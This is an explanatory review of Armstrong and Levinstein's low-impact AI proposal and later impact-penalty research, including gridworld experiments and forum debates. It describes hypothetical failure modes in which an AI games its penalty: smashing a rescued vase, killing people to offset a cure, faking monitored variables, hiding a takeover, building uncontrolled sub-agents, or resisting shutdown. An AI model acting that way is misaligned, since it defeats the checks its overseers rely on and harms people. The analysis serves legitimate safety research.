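# Armstrong and Levinstein's "Low Impact Artificial Intelligences": the proposals and their reception

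## The penalty for impact and the world where the AI is never switched on

A low-impact AI is built to do its task while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein tried to express this idea mathematically. Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Levinstein was his colleague at Oxford. Their paper is theoretical and contains no experiments.

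Armstrong and Levinstein begin by observing that harmless goals become dangerous in a sufficiently powerful system. A weak AI with the goal "filter spam" sorts incoming messages, but a very powerful one could meet the same goal by shutting down the internet. An AI could meet the goal "cure this person's cancer" by killing her, since the cancer cells would die too. An AI that makes paperclips has a reason to seize the Earth's resources and then move on to other planets.

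The usual remedy is to lengthen the instruction: filter spam, and don't kill anyone, and don't imprison anyone, and don't make people less free. But the list has to grow with the AI's power, because each new capability makes possible harms that nobody thought to forbid. Armstrong and Levinstein try to replace the list with a penalty on change in general. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, a review of later work on this approach, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain why it might succeed. People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes can roughly substitute for everything the designer forgot to mention, though it penalises welcome changes too.

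### From forum posts to paper

Armstrong had been developing the idea on the forum LessWrong for some years. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a 2012 post asking readers for mathematical help, he imagined a "master" AI whose only permitted action is to write the source code of a second, "disciple" AI. The code travels down a wire, and a random event has a small chance of erasing it on the way. The disciple's impact is the difference between the futures the master predicts with and without the disciple.

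Armstrong's follow-up of 14 February 2013, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, describes a master AI and its disciple in a box with tools for making paperclips and an antimatter bomb set to go off after an hour. After half an hour, a random process either copies the master's code to the disciple or fails to, with equal probability. The master maximises a utility minus a penalty, and Armstrong saw three kinds of disciple it might write: one that does nothing, one that makes a paperclip or two, and one that takes over the universe to be more certain of making its paperclip. He hoped the penalty would select the second kind. The bomb would destroy any paperclips anyway, and he left for later the question of how to get useful work out of such a system.

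The paper is dated 2015. Armstrong (2017), in *Paper on reduced impact ideas*, announced it on 23 May 2017 as a write-up of this earlier thinking, and it appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 30 May. The paper drops the master and the disciple, so the restricted AI is now the same one that the random event starts or fails to start. This design is simpler but has a drawback. In the forum posts, the random event lay in the master's future, so the master could treat both outcomes as possible. In the paper, the event is over before the AI can reason about anything, so the AI has to work from a prior probability distribution, as though it did not yet know that it was running.

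### Utility minus penalty

The whole approach fits in one line:

U = u − μR

Here u is the active goal, a utility function that scores outcomes by how well they accomplish the task. R is the penalty, which measures how much the AI changes the world. The scaling factor μ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the goal. Choosing μ is a separate problem. The AI takes the action it expects to yield the highest U.

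Armstrong and Levinstein require u to have an upper bound. To see why, suppose u runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing incurs no penalty. Doing nothing then scores at least 0, while a plan with penalty R scores at most 1 − μR. That maximum falls below 0 once R exceeds 1/μ, so no plan with a larger penalty can beat doing nothing, however well it serves the goal. A commenter made essentially this argument under the 2012 post. If u has no bound and every extra paperclip adds to the score, enough paperclips can outweigh any finite penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein also want a near-maximum score to be fairly easy to reach, so that the AI has little to gain from drastic measures to raise it further.

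Armstrong and Levinstein put no bound on R. But their first formula for R is a difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so the penalty can outweigh the full range of u only if μ is large enough.

### The noisy wire

Armstrong and Levinstein measure the AI's impact by comparison with the world in which it never starts, and they build that possibility into the hardware. The signal that starts the AI runs along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas. The signal nearly always gets through, an event they call X, and the AI comes on. Very occasionally the gas interrupts the signal, an event they call ¬X ("not X"), and the AI stays off. The AI counts as low-impact if the world given X is "not too dissimilar" from the world given ¬X. "The world" here means a probability distribution over possible worlds, so the comparison is between two sets of expectations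 rather than two individual histories.

The gas is there because conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition. If the AI were certain to start, "the probability of this world, given that the AI did not start" would be undefined. Any nonzero chance that the AI does not start avoids this problem. The exact size of that chance does not affect the conditional probabilities, so designers who want to use their AI can set the probability of X very close to 1.

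Armstrong and Levinstein note a problem in a footnote. If the signal failed, the humans would probably question their probability estimates and try again, so the supposedly AI-free world would soon have an AI in it. They refer to some of Armstrong's other posts for possible fixes but don't discuss the problem further. It gets worse as X becomes more certain, because a one-in-a-billion failure looks much more like an engineering mistake than a one-in-ten failure does.

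Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity. It describes what one should expect on *learning* that the signal to switch on the AI failed, including whatever the failure reveals about the engineers. One could instead ask the causal question of what would happen if something blocked the signal and all else stayed the same. They mention this alternative in a footnote as possibly preferable for anyone interested in the AI's effects rather than in what its activation is evidence for, but they do not develop it.

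The last part of the setup is a sealed box that keeps people from noticing whether the AI is on, whereas boxes in AI safety usually keep an AI from acting on the outside world. If people could tell, they would talk about it and act on it, and the worlds given X and ¬X would differ before the AI had decided anything. With the box in place, any visible difference should come from the AI's decisions rather than its existence.

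The box is more important than the paper's brief discussion of it suggests. The argument for a bounded u relies on the AI incurring no penalty if it does nothing. But an AI that is on and idle still differs from one that is off, and only the box keeps that difference small.

### Never switched on, or doing nothing?

Most later researchers replaced the blocked signal with a "no-op" action, which is easier to program and has the agent do nothing for one step. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two are not equivalent, because an agent can affect its surroundings just by being present. For example, people have to walk around a robot standing still in a corridor.

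The original baseline, a world where the AI is never switched on, remains in use. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) count an AI's performance as harmful if it falls below the value of the world when "no agent is deployed". They give that world its own transition rule, separate from every action the agent could take. They use it to define a catastrophe but do not build it into a penalty.

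Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind ran the best-known experiments on baselines, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018, revised 2019). They cite Armstrong and Levinstein for the idea of comparing with inaction. (They describe X as the event that the AI is never turned on, but in the original that event is ¬X.) They test the no-op version and assume that a no-op has the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. They also compare individual states of the world, rather than probability distributions as Armstrong and Levinstein do. Their results therefore apply more to the logic of the baseline than to the exact proposal.

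Krakovna and colleagues split an impact penalty into a baseline and a deviation measure, the rule for how far the present state lies from that baseline. They then tried three baselines:

- The **starting state** is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The **inaction** baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
- The **stepwise inaction** baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action only.

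They ran these in gridworlds, toy environments in which an agent moves from square to square. In the Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry human, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which it can do in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. The designers want it to leave the sushi alone. In the Vase environment, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off and should then stay put for the rest of the 20-step episode.

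The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation. It explored less and less over 9,000 episodes, then ran for 1,000 more with no exploration. The researchers combined each baseline with several deviation measures, including relative reachability (how many states the agent can still get to) and attainable utility (how well it could still pursue various other goals). For each combination they tried eight penalty strengths, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that did best on a performance score hidden from the agent, where 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

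| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty at all | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 with relative reachability or attainable utility | Good with every measure |
| Inaction | Close to 1 with every measure | 0 with several measures, good with a few |
| Stepwise inaction | Close to 1 with every measure | Good with every measure |

When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the penalty would have counted the human eating it as a change. One cruder measure avoided this, but only because it was already at its maximum whatever the agent did. The inaction baseline removed the problem, since the human eats the sushi even without the agent.

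The same inaction baseline failed in the Vase environment. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected its 50 points and put the vase back to be smashed. The exceptions were mostly versions that penalised only irreversible losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so in those versions the agent incurred no penalty for it and had no reason to put the vase back.

The agent with no penalty, in the top row of the table, scored 0.98 on the vase, so the penalty itself caused the bad behaviour in this test. Because each penalty ran at its best available strength, poor tuning is unlikely to explain a score of 0.

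### Offsetting

In the baseline world, where the agent does nothing, the vase breaks. Once the agent has rescued the vase and received its reward, it incurs a penalty at every further step that the vase stays intact, because this differs from the baseline. The agent can avoid further penalties by breaking the vase, a behaviour Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

A commenter raised a similar objection under Armstrong's original 2012 post, imagining an AI that answers a question with "YES". Reading the word makes someone sneeze, and the sneeze happens to prevent a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself, imitating a hurricane as closely as it can. Another commenter replied that the penalty depends on the AI's probabilities. Nobody can foresee which sneeze will stop which hurricane, so the chance that Florida is destroyed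 is about the same either way, and the AI has nothing to correct. This is a fair answer for effects too chaotic to predict, but it doesn't resolve the vase case, because the agent can predict what will happen to the vase.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise baseline to remove the incentive. At each step, the agent compares acting with not acting from the current state. It is penalized once for lifting the vase, when it lifts it. After that, the safe vase is part of the baseline, so putting it back would count as a new impact. The method caught on, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it because it penalizes each effect only once and does not penalize inaction.

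However, because the stepwise baseline ignores the past, it also ignores what the agent has already set in motion. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, then by the time the vase lands, it would break whatever the agent did next, so the agent incurs no penalty for breaking it. Turner and colleagues address this by simulating the future after the action and the future after a no-op, and comparing the two. Dropping the vase then incurs a penalty, but Krakovna and colleagues observe another weakness. At any moment when a car is on a winding road, doing nothing would lead to a crash, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty. Lindner and colleagues regard finding a safe baseline for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem. The blocked wire looks better here than the no-op, since a human would presumably be steering if the AI had never started.

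Even with simulated futures, the stepwise agent has no reason to prevent the delayed effects of its earlier actions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the default outcome is a broken vase, so it has no incentive to go back and close the door. The group had favoured the stepwise baseline a year earlier but now recommended running the baseline from the beginning, which is closer to what Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed.

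That lets offsetting back in. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), suggests in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* leaving the task reward to block the bad kind. If the reward counts every moment the vase is whole, and not just the instant of rescue, the agent no longer gains by smashing it. Armstrong and Levinstein's u could do the same if it scored the lasting result. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for other side effects, that many tasks have no clear finished state to reward, and that an agent that keeps earning reward after the job is done has a reason to resist being shut down. They also note that designers often leave the consequences that make a task worth doing out of the reward, and they call offsetting "still an unsolved problem".

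Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, accept that some offsetting is desirable and suggest that whether it is safe depends on how long ago the change was made. A robot that opens a door on its way to buy groceries should close it behind itself, and undoing a temporary disturbance like that rarely hurts anyone. Reversing a change made long ago can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. As a possible compromise, they suggest that the agent plan over a limited window and compare the result with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would still offset within the window, and it would miss any harm that arrives later.

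## Measuring impact with billions of variables: "twenty billion questions"

Comparing the world given X with the world given ¬X runs into what Armstrong and Levinstein call the "fundamental challenge", which is that everything an AI does or refrains from doing physically changes its whole future. Whether a signal gets through a wire affects where some particles are, those particles move others, and the differences keep growing, so the two worlds are never exactly alike. A useful impact measure has to ignore differences nobody minds, such as the atoms of the US president sitting slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been, and still give a high number if the AI escapes from its box and eliminates humanity.

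Chaos makes impact harder to measure, because a tiny initial difference in a chaotic system such as the weather can grow into a large one. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a very close election in which the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter. He chooses Alice over Bob partly because he ate apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins as a result. The breakfast had a large effect, but they think it should not count as high impact, since many other trivial things could have swung the election.

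Armstrong and Levinstein therefore count only changes that are predictable from knowing that X happened. If the AI can't tell which breakfast favours Alice, her chance of winning is the same given X and given ¬X, and the breakfast has no measured impact. If the AI knew the voter well enough to foresee the effect of apricots, serving the same breakfast would have a measured impact.

The measure thus depends on what the AI knows. Armstrong and Levinstein see this as an advantage, because the AI's difficulty in predicting its small, accidental effects helps to separate them from large, deliberate ones. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong considered an AI that is better at predicting chaotic effects than its designers assumed. More of its effects then count, so the penalty rises and doing nothing becomes more attractive. He thought this was a great security feature, although the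 setup fails if the AI always does nothing.

### Sorting worlds into cells

Comparing the probabilities of completely described worlds given X and given ¬X does not measure the AI's impact. Each such world either contains the running AI or does not, so its probability is zero under one of the two conditions. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore use coarse-graining, grouping possible worlds into cells and treating all the worlds in a cell as the same.

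The designers first choose a very large number of variables. For any world w, the world vector V_w is the list of values that those variables take in w, and two worlds belong to the same cell if their vectors are identical. (For a continuous variable such as temperature, the designers divide the range into intervals.) A cell can contain worlds with the AI and worlds without it, so it can have a positive probability in both cases. If the AI made no predictable difference to the variables, every cell would satisfy

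P(V_w | X) = P(V_w | ¬X)

The penalty is the largest departure from this equality:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Suppose the only variable were the winner of the election, and the AI raised Alice's chance from 50% to 60%. There would be two cells, the probability of each would change by 0.1, and R would be 0.1. Armstrong and Levinstein add that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work.

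### Choosing the variables

Their sample variables are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Armstrong's list in *The mathematics of reduced impact* included the volume of sewage pumped through every city, ticket prices for travelling circuses and the amount of pesticide used on strawberries.

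Few of these variables matter much in themselves. The aim is to describe the world in such varied detail that an AI could not gain great power without changing some of the variables. Armstrong and Levinstein think this would take millions or even billions of them. Each extra yes/no variable doubles the number of possible cells, so with a billion variables the number of cells would have about 300 million digits. They expect a harmful plan to become rapidly harder to find as the list grows, because the AI has to satisfy all the constraints at once.

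With so many variables, the designers do not have to define each one precisely. They could define the stock exchange's closing numbers as the output of a specific wire. In a world without a stock exchange, that wire might carry noise or nothing, but its output would still sort worlds into cells. No one has to measure the variables either, since the AI only estimates how likely each cell is.

Loose definitions make the variables easier to fake. An AI that controlled the wire could send plausible closing numbers whatever had happened to the stock exchange. Armstrong had already conceded in the 2012 post that an AI might take over the cosmos with little effect on the measurements it uses to track GDP. He suggested adding more measurements, varying the ways of estimating them, or giving the AI a good enough model of the world that its beliefs are about the economy itself.

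The designers must also leave out variables that would differ between X and ¬X however harmlessly the AI behaved, such as its own electricity consumption. They can include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful AI could gain control of the world and then set the variables to any values it wanted. The method therefore has to stop the AI before it begins sweeping changes. Their formula does not specify what time the variables describe. If they described only the world a year from now, an AI could seize power this month and restore everything by then. Armstrong had earlier suggested penalising the largest deviation at any moment, so that undoing the changes later would not cancel the penalty for seizing power. But over a long enough period any useful AI will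 predictably change something, so this maximum would always be high unless later deviations counted for less.

### The largest difference or the sum

In the 2012 version, which had only "twenty (million) questions", Armstrong added up the differences over all the cells. The 2015 formula uses only the largest difference. Armstrong and Levinstein give no numerical example, but simple arithmetic shows that this choice matters a great deal.

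A small example has 20 yes/no variables. Nineteen of them behave like independent tosses of a fair coin, whether or not the AI is on. The last is whether humanity is alive, which is certain if the AI is off (¬X) and impossible if it is on (X). There are 2^19 = 524,288 equally likely cells given ¬X, all with humanity alive, and another 524,288 given X, all with humanity extinct. No cell is possible in both cases, yet the probability of each cell differs by only 1/524,288 between them, so R is 1/524,288, or about 0.000002.

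Now suppose the AI fixes all 20 variables at particular values, even harmless ones. One cell then has a probability of 1, up from at most 1/524,288, and R is about 1.

The formula gives a high number when the AI concentrates probability on a few outcomes, but a number near zero when it shifts probability from one wide range of outcomes to another. Adding variables makes this worse, contrary to what Armstrong and Levinstein expected, because each additional coin toss halves the penalty for extinction. Designers could raise the scaling factor μ to compensate, but the right value would depend on how random all the other variables are, and with a billion of them it could be astronomically large.

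Adding up the differences avoids this problem. Half the sum is the total variation distance, a standard statistical measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the extinction example, 1,048,576 cells each change by 1/524,288, so the sum is 2 and the total variation distance is 1, its maximum.

With very many variables, though, the sum is too sensitive. Suppose an AI raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.5001 in each of a billion independent yes/no variables. The average number of "yes" answers rises by 100,000 from 500 million, which is more than six times the standard deviation of about 15,800. Anyone who saw all billion answers could almost always tell whether the AI was on, and half the summed difference is above 0.99. An AI that changes every variable very slightly would therefore incur nearly the same penalty as one that kills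 everybody.

Both versions also ignore how bad a change is. A commenter under *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* objected that a penalty based on the overlap between distributions can be low when the AI "really" has a small probability of a huge impact. If a plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction and otherwise changes nothing, half the summed difference is at most 0.001, and it can be just as large for a plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of altering the price of circus tickets.

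A diagram in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper suggests another reading. It shows the variables as the sides of a box within which the AI must stay, which would fit a rule that compares each variable separately and takes the largest change. Such a rule would give 1 for the extinction example and 0.0001 for the billion small nudges. It is also closer to what Armstrong wanted, because a single disturbed variable would count even if all the others looked normal. But it would miss changes in how variables are related. If the AI made a thousand normally independent coin tosses always match, each toss would still have even odds, and the rule would give 0.

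### Would the AI force the world to stay on course?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a more basic objection in the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He predicted that the AI would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out its butterfly effects and force the world as close as possible to the path it would have taken without the AI. In his view, weighting the variables differently would not help, because an AI that had to minimise a huge penalty over the whole world would inevitably exert a great deal of power.

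Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped Armstrong with the post, shared Yudkowsky's pessimism about such proposals but thought that a bounded active goal answered this criticism. The designers need a penalty that reliably exceeds whatever the AI would gain towards its goal by using massive nanotechnology, but that doesn't exceed the gain from at least one useful action. For example, the penalty could consider only the world outside a well-insulated box during the next hour. The designers would sterilise the box and look inside only when the hour was up.

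Yudkowsky replied that physics is not that stable, and even differences in how transistors fire would spread out of a sterilised box and grow. If every other action carried a huge penalty, the AI would always choose the designated "null" action. But a null action still leaves some details open, such as the exact timing of a display or the radiation from the circuits. The AI could use those details to serve its other goals while still taking the null action.

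Christiano answered that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs, as it does in the case of the sneeze that prevents a hurricane. He offered a simplified model in which a hurricane occurs if an odd number of a million separate events happen. Changing one event always changes the outcome, but if even one of the others is a fair coin toss, the chance of a hurricane is exactly 50% either way.

Partial knowledge helps the AI very little in this model. If it is 90% sure of each of 100 other events, changing one more event shifts the probability of a hurricane by 0.8^100, or about two in ten billion. The measure relies on the AI's beliefs, which is also why Armstrong wanted the AI to estimate the two probabilities separately and then subtract. An AI that estimated the difference between the two worlds directly would expect hurricanes to strike in different places in each, and would count that as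 a large impact even without knowing where.

Another commenter, wedrifid, described an effect that the AI *can* foresee. Researchers ask it whether a certain computer program ever halts. The AI works out that the answer is yes, which proves a theorem that will lead to new physics and then to a new way of producing energy. Refusing to answer might be even worse, because it would reveal that the answer is important. The AI reasons that it must minimise its effect on the world, and the story ends with "BOOM!" Yudkowsky agreed that a single predictable effect like this was enough to defeat the proposal.

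The part of the objection about refusing is weaker against Armstrong and Levinstein's later design, where people can't tell whether the AI is on and would also get silence if it were off. The rest is harder to answer, since people usually ask a question because the answer will make a difference, and a capable AI can often predict that difference.

Christiano went back to his one-hour limit. The AI writes its answer in a protected register, the operators destroy everything else in the box, and they read the register only after the hour has passed. The answer may then change the world greatly, but the AI has no incentive to prevent this. Yudkowsky asked whether the safety came from the impact measure or just from the short time horizon, the limited output and the destruction of the computer. Christiano replied that the penalty discourages the AI from breaking out of the box to secure its reward,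 and so formalises the instruction to stay inside. He had pursued the argument only to show that butterfly effects were not an obstacle, and he doubted that anyone could define a low-impact AI for more general tasks.

Predictable effects cause problems even when the AI does what its designers want. Suppose it cures cancer and annual deaths are one of the variables. Deaths fall below the level expected given ¬X, and the AI can reduce its penalty by offsetting the cure, killing enough people to restore that level. Bounding the active goal does not remove this incentive, because the AI has already earned its reward for the cure.

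An AI that expects to perform several tasks also has a reason to keep the world stable between them. During its first task it might set up a weather-control system so that its later actions disturb the weather less. It might even alter its programmers' minds so that they behave as they would have without it.

Chaos can create the opposite problem, in which the penalty gives the AI no reason to limit what it changes. If the penalty counted all physical changes, including unforeseeable ones, every action would already count as rearranging the whole atmosphere, and deliberately causing a hurricane would add nothing to the penalty. Counting only predictable changes deals with the hurricane, because the AI knows it is causing one. Whether it also deals with an AI that releases a poison without knowing who will be hurt depends on the variables. Variables for individual people might barely change,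 but a variable for total deaths would show the harm, because the AI may be able to predict that more people will die without knowing which ones.

### Which changes should count?

Naiff and Goel report an example of Armstrong's that shows why measuring impact by physical size fails, even though it may seem more objective. An AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that the orbits of the planets will deviate significantly within a billion years as a result. It can estimate these deviations, which displace so much mass that killing every human being is a trivial impact by comparison. An AI that weighed changes by mass could therefore accept human extinction in order to correct the orbits.

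The 2015 formula does not rank changes by mass or by any other criterion. The rotation of Io and the survival of humanity could each be one variable among billions. The designers' idea of what matters affects the measure only through their choice of variables.

Naiff and Goel conclude that an impact measure needs some information about what people care about. They think this is easier to obtain than a full account of human values, because people agree more about how large a change is than about whether it is good. They say Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Where people disagree, designers can be cautious and count an action as impactful if anyone would. The variables can also stand in for what people value, provided the two change together. For instance, few people care about the moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would affect many things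 they do care about.

Naiff and Goel also restate the twenty-billion-questions measure for a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions. They replace the variables with feature functions φ_1 to φ_N, each of which assigns a number to a state. The agent's state s and the baseline state s_b then each have a list of N numbers, and the designers choose a rule for how far apart the lists are. One option is the expected value of the largest difference:

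D = E[max over i of |φ_i(s) − φ_i(s_b)|]

This version measures how far each feature moves, whereas cells can only be the same or different. But its result depends on the units. A stock index in the thousands will outweigh a feature that runs from 0 to 1 unless the designers rescale them, and choosing the scales means deciding how much each feature matters.

Naiff and Goel see an advantage in measuring impact with feature functions rather than by what the agent itself can do. An agent can sometimes get round a measure of its own abilities by building a second agent that it does not control. Feature functions describe the state of the world, so it makes no difference which agent changed it.

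The suggested formula also reintroduces the problem of chaos, because it subtracts before it averages, the order Armstrong had warned against. If the 19 coin tosses fall independently in the agent's world and the baseline world, at least one will almost certainly differ, so D is about 1 even if the agent does nothing. Averaging each feature before subtracting would give 0 for the idle agent and 1 for the agent that causes extinction, but it would miss any plan that makes extreme values more likely without changing the averages.

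## Measuring impact by information, and by what an agent could achieve

Every version of the twenty-billion-questions measure requires the designers to decide what to record about the world. Armstrong and Levinstein also propose three measures that need no list of physical variables. These measures start from how much someone would learn about the future by finding out whether the AI was on.

### How much the answer matters

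If an AI has taken over the world, knowing that it is on helps more with predicting the future than almost any other fact. If it has made one paperclip, the same knowledge is nearly worthless. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the importance of X, and measure it with utility functions:

R = max over u′ and S of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

Here u′ is any member of a large collection of utility functions, each of which scores the future by a different standard. S is any set of background facts that could be true whether or not the AI is on. E is the expected score. The penalty is the largest gap between the two expected scores over all choices of u′ and S.

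The background facts are included to reveal effects that cancel out on average. Suppose the AI bets a city's savings on a fair coin toss that doubles them or wipes them out. The expected savings are the same given X and given ¬X. If S includes the fact that the coin landed tails, the expected savings given X and S are very different from those given ¬X and S.

But this also removes some of the protection that chaos gave. In Christiano's hurricane model, an AI that changes one of the million events leaves the chance of a hurricane at 50%. If S lists how all the other events turned out, that one change decides whether the hurricane occurs, so the gap is as large as possible. The designers would have to keep such detailed facts out of S, but the paper gives no rule for doing so.

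To choose the utility functions, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI or another superintelligence pick a class likely to cover everything humans might care about. The designers would add others in case the class missed something, and remove any that depend directly on whether the AI is on. But the collection can't be too broad. If it contained every function that scores worlds between 0 and 1, one of them would give 1 to exactly those worlds that the AI makes more likely and 0 to the rest. The largest gap would then be at least the total variation distance, which is nearly as high for a billion tiny nudges as for human extinction. The formula also lacks a common scale, since doubling all of a utility function's scores doubles its gap without changing the preferences it represents.

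### Whether anyone could tell

Armstrong and Levinstein regard a person as a model of low impact if all the evidence available today leaves it entirely open whether that person lived in nineteenth-century London. Their second measure applies the same test to the AI. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power receives data from a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years on, and tries to work out whether the AI was ever on.

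With the whole slice, such a reasoner might always succeed, however little the AI did. So they feed it a random share of the data, ρ, and look for the smallest share that settles the matter:

R = smallest ρ such that E′[P(g | X) / P(g | ¬X)] > 10 or E′[P(g | ¬X) / P(g | X)] > 10

The sample g contains a share ρ of the data. P is the ideal reasoner's probability, and E′ is the real AI's estimate of what that reasoner would find. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that the threshold of 10 is somewhat arbitrary. For someone who began with even odds, it means odds of 10 to 1 that the AI was on, or 10 to 1 that it was off.

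Suppose, for example, that the AI alters certain records so that each is certain to read "yes" if the AI is on, and has a one-half probability of reading "yes" if it is off. Each altered record in the sample then doubles the first ratio. If the AI has altered a million records in a very large slice, the expected ratio passes 10 once the sample holds about 2.3 millionths of the data. With five altered records, the sample must hold about 59% of the data. With three, the ratio can't exceed 8 even with all the data, so the formula gives no number.

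So this R falls as impact rises. Using it directly in U = u − μR would penalise an AI more for leaving fewer traces. The designers have to reverse it, for example by using 1 − R and setting R to 1 when no amount of data is enough.

Another problem with averaging ratios is that one unlikely clue can dominate the average. If a sample has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a clue that is ten thousand times as likely with the AI on, that clue alone adds 10 to the expected ratio, even if the other 999 samples in a thousand reveal nothing.

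An AI that has to be undetectable might also seem to have a reason to hide any harm it does. A commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* had raised this objection to Armstrong's earlier penalty. In this scenario, the AI makes its paperclip, then very carefully takes over the universe so that nobody ever finds out about the paperclip or the takeover. Strengthening the penalty would make this "cover-up AI" less likely, but would also make the paperclip harder to produce at all.

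Armstrong replied that the AI itself, not people, has to be unable to detect the difference, because an AI that can't tell a world it has taken over from one it hasn't can't plan a takeover. The commenter answered that the AI might know about the difference and still accept it if the penalty was small enough. Armstrong then compared three worlds: one where the AI does nothing, one where it takes over secretly and one where it takes over openly. The AI can tell all three apart with certainty, so he thought the secret takeover should carry as large a penalty as the open one.

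The commenter's last point was about how the penalty combines many small differences in probability. Armstrong's answer works if the penalty adds them up, but not if it takes only the largest, as the twenty-billion-questions formula does.

The 2015 measure gives some protection against a cover-up, because the ideal reasoner's sample includes data that no human would examine. Its weakness is that it counts how widely the traces are spread, and a single buried machine programmed to act in the fifty-first year would alter very little of the data in the fiftieth.

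### Comparing the shapes of two futures

The third measure compares how probability is spread over possible futures, regardless of what those futures contain. Armstrong and Levinstein reason that without a powerful AI, probability is spread over a great many futures, whereas an unconstrained AI would steer the world towards the few that suit its goal. One could compare the two distributions by their means, variances and peaks. These depend on how one measures the distance between worlds, so ideally they would stay similar under many distance measures.

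The standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = sum over w of P(w) × log(P(w) / Q(w))

If P is the distribution given ¬X and Q the distribution given X, every world in which the AI stayed off has some probability under P and none under Q. The formula then divides by zero, so the divergence is infinite whatever the AI does. It is also infinite if the two distributions are swapped.

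Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a bounded member of another family, the Bregman divergences, and leave open whether it would work. The simplest is the sum of the squared differences in probability, which depends almost entirely on how concentrated the probability is on a few futures. If there are a million equally likely futures without the AI and a million different, equally likely futures with it, the sum is two millionths, even if humanity is extinct in every one of the second million. If the AI instead brings about a single new future for certain, the sum is just over 1.

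Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge a general weakness in this approach. An AI might tightly optimise the world for its goal and still produce a distribution formally similar to the one without it. The approach fails even in simple cases. If Alice has a 90% chance of winning an election without the AI and Bob has a 90% chance with it, the two distributions have exactly the same shape.

### From what happens to what is possible

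Little published work followed for several years. Barnett (2019), in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, dates the revival to relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, and notes that both differ conceptually from the earlier research. Both measure what an agent could still do from its current state.

Krakovna and colleagues begin with how easily an agent can get from state x to state y:

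reach(x, y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps the journey takes, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The value is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Penalising the agent only for losing the way back to the baseline state would give the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since neither is reversible. Relative reachability therefore averages the losses over all states:

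d = average over s of max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s), 0)

This penalty is larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one, but each additional vase adds less to it. Suppose that a state is just a list of which of a hundred vases are intact, that broken vases stay broken, and that γ is 1. Breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. After ten the penalty is above 0.999, so breaking the other ninety adds less than 0.001 in total.

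Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with goals. Turner and colleagues give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its task. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that function as well as possible. The penalty compares this with doing nothing:

penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

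The agent's new reward is its task reward minus λ times this penalty, where the penalty is first divided by the sum of the Q_i(s, no-op). This division keeps the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards from affecting the result, a safeguard the importance formula lacks. If each vase has its own auxiliary goal, each broken vase can also count equally.

λ has the same job as the scaling factor μ, and the division makes one of its limits easy to find. In several of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve nothing further. The penalty then equals the whole sum it is divided by, and finishing is worth 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finishes.

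The auxiliary goals do not have to resemble anything people want. The team generated them at random, usually thirty at a time, and found that five were enough. They take this as evidence that abilities to pursue different goals tend to increase and decrease together, so protecting some of these abilities also protects others.
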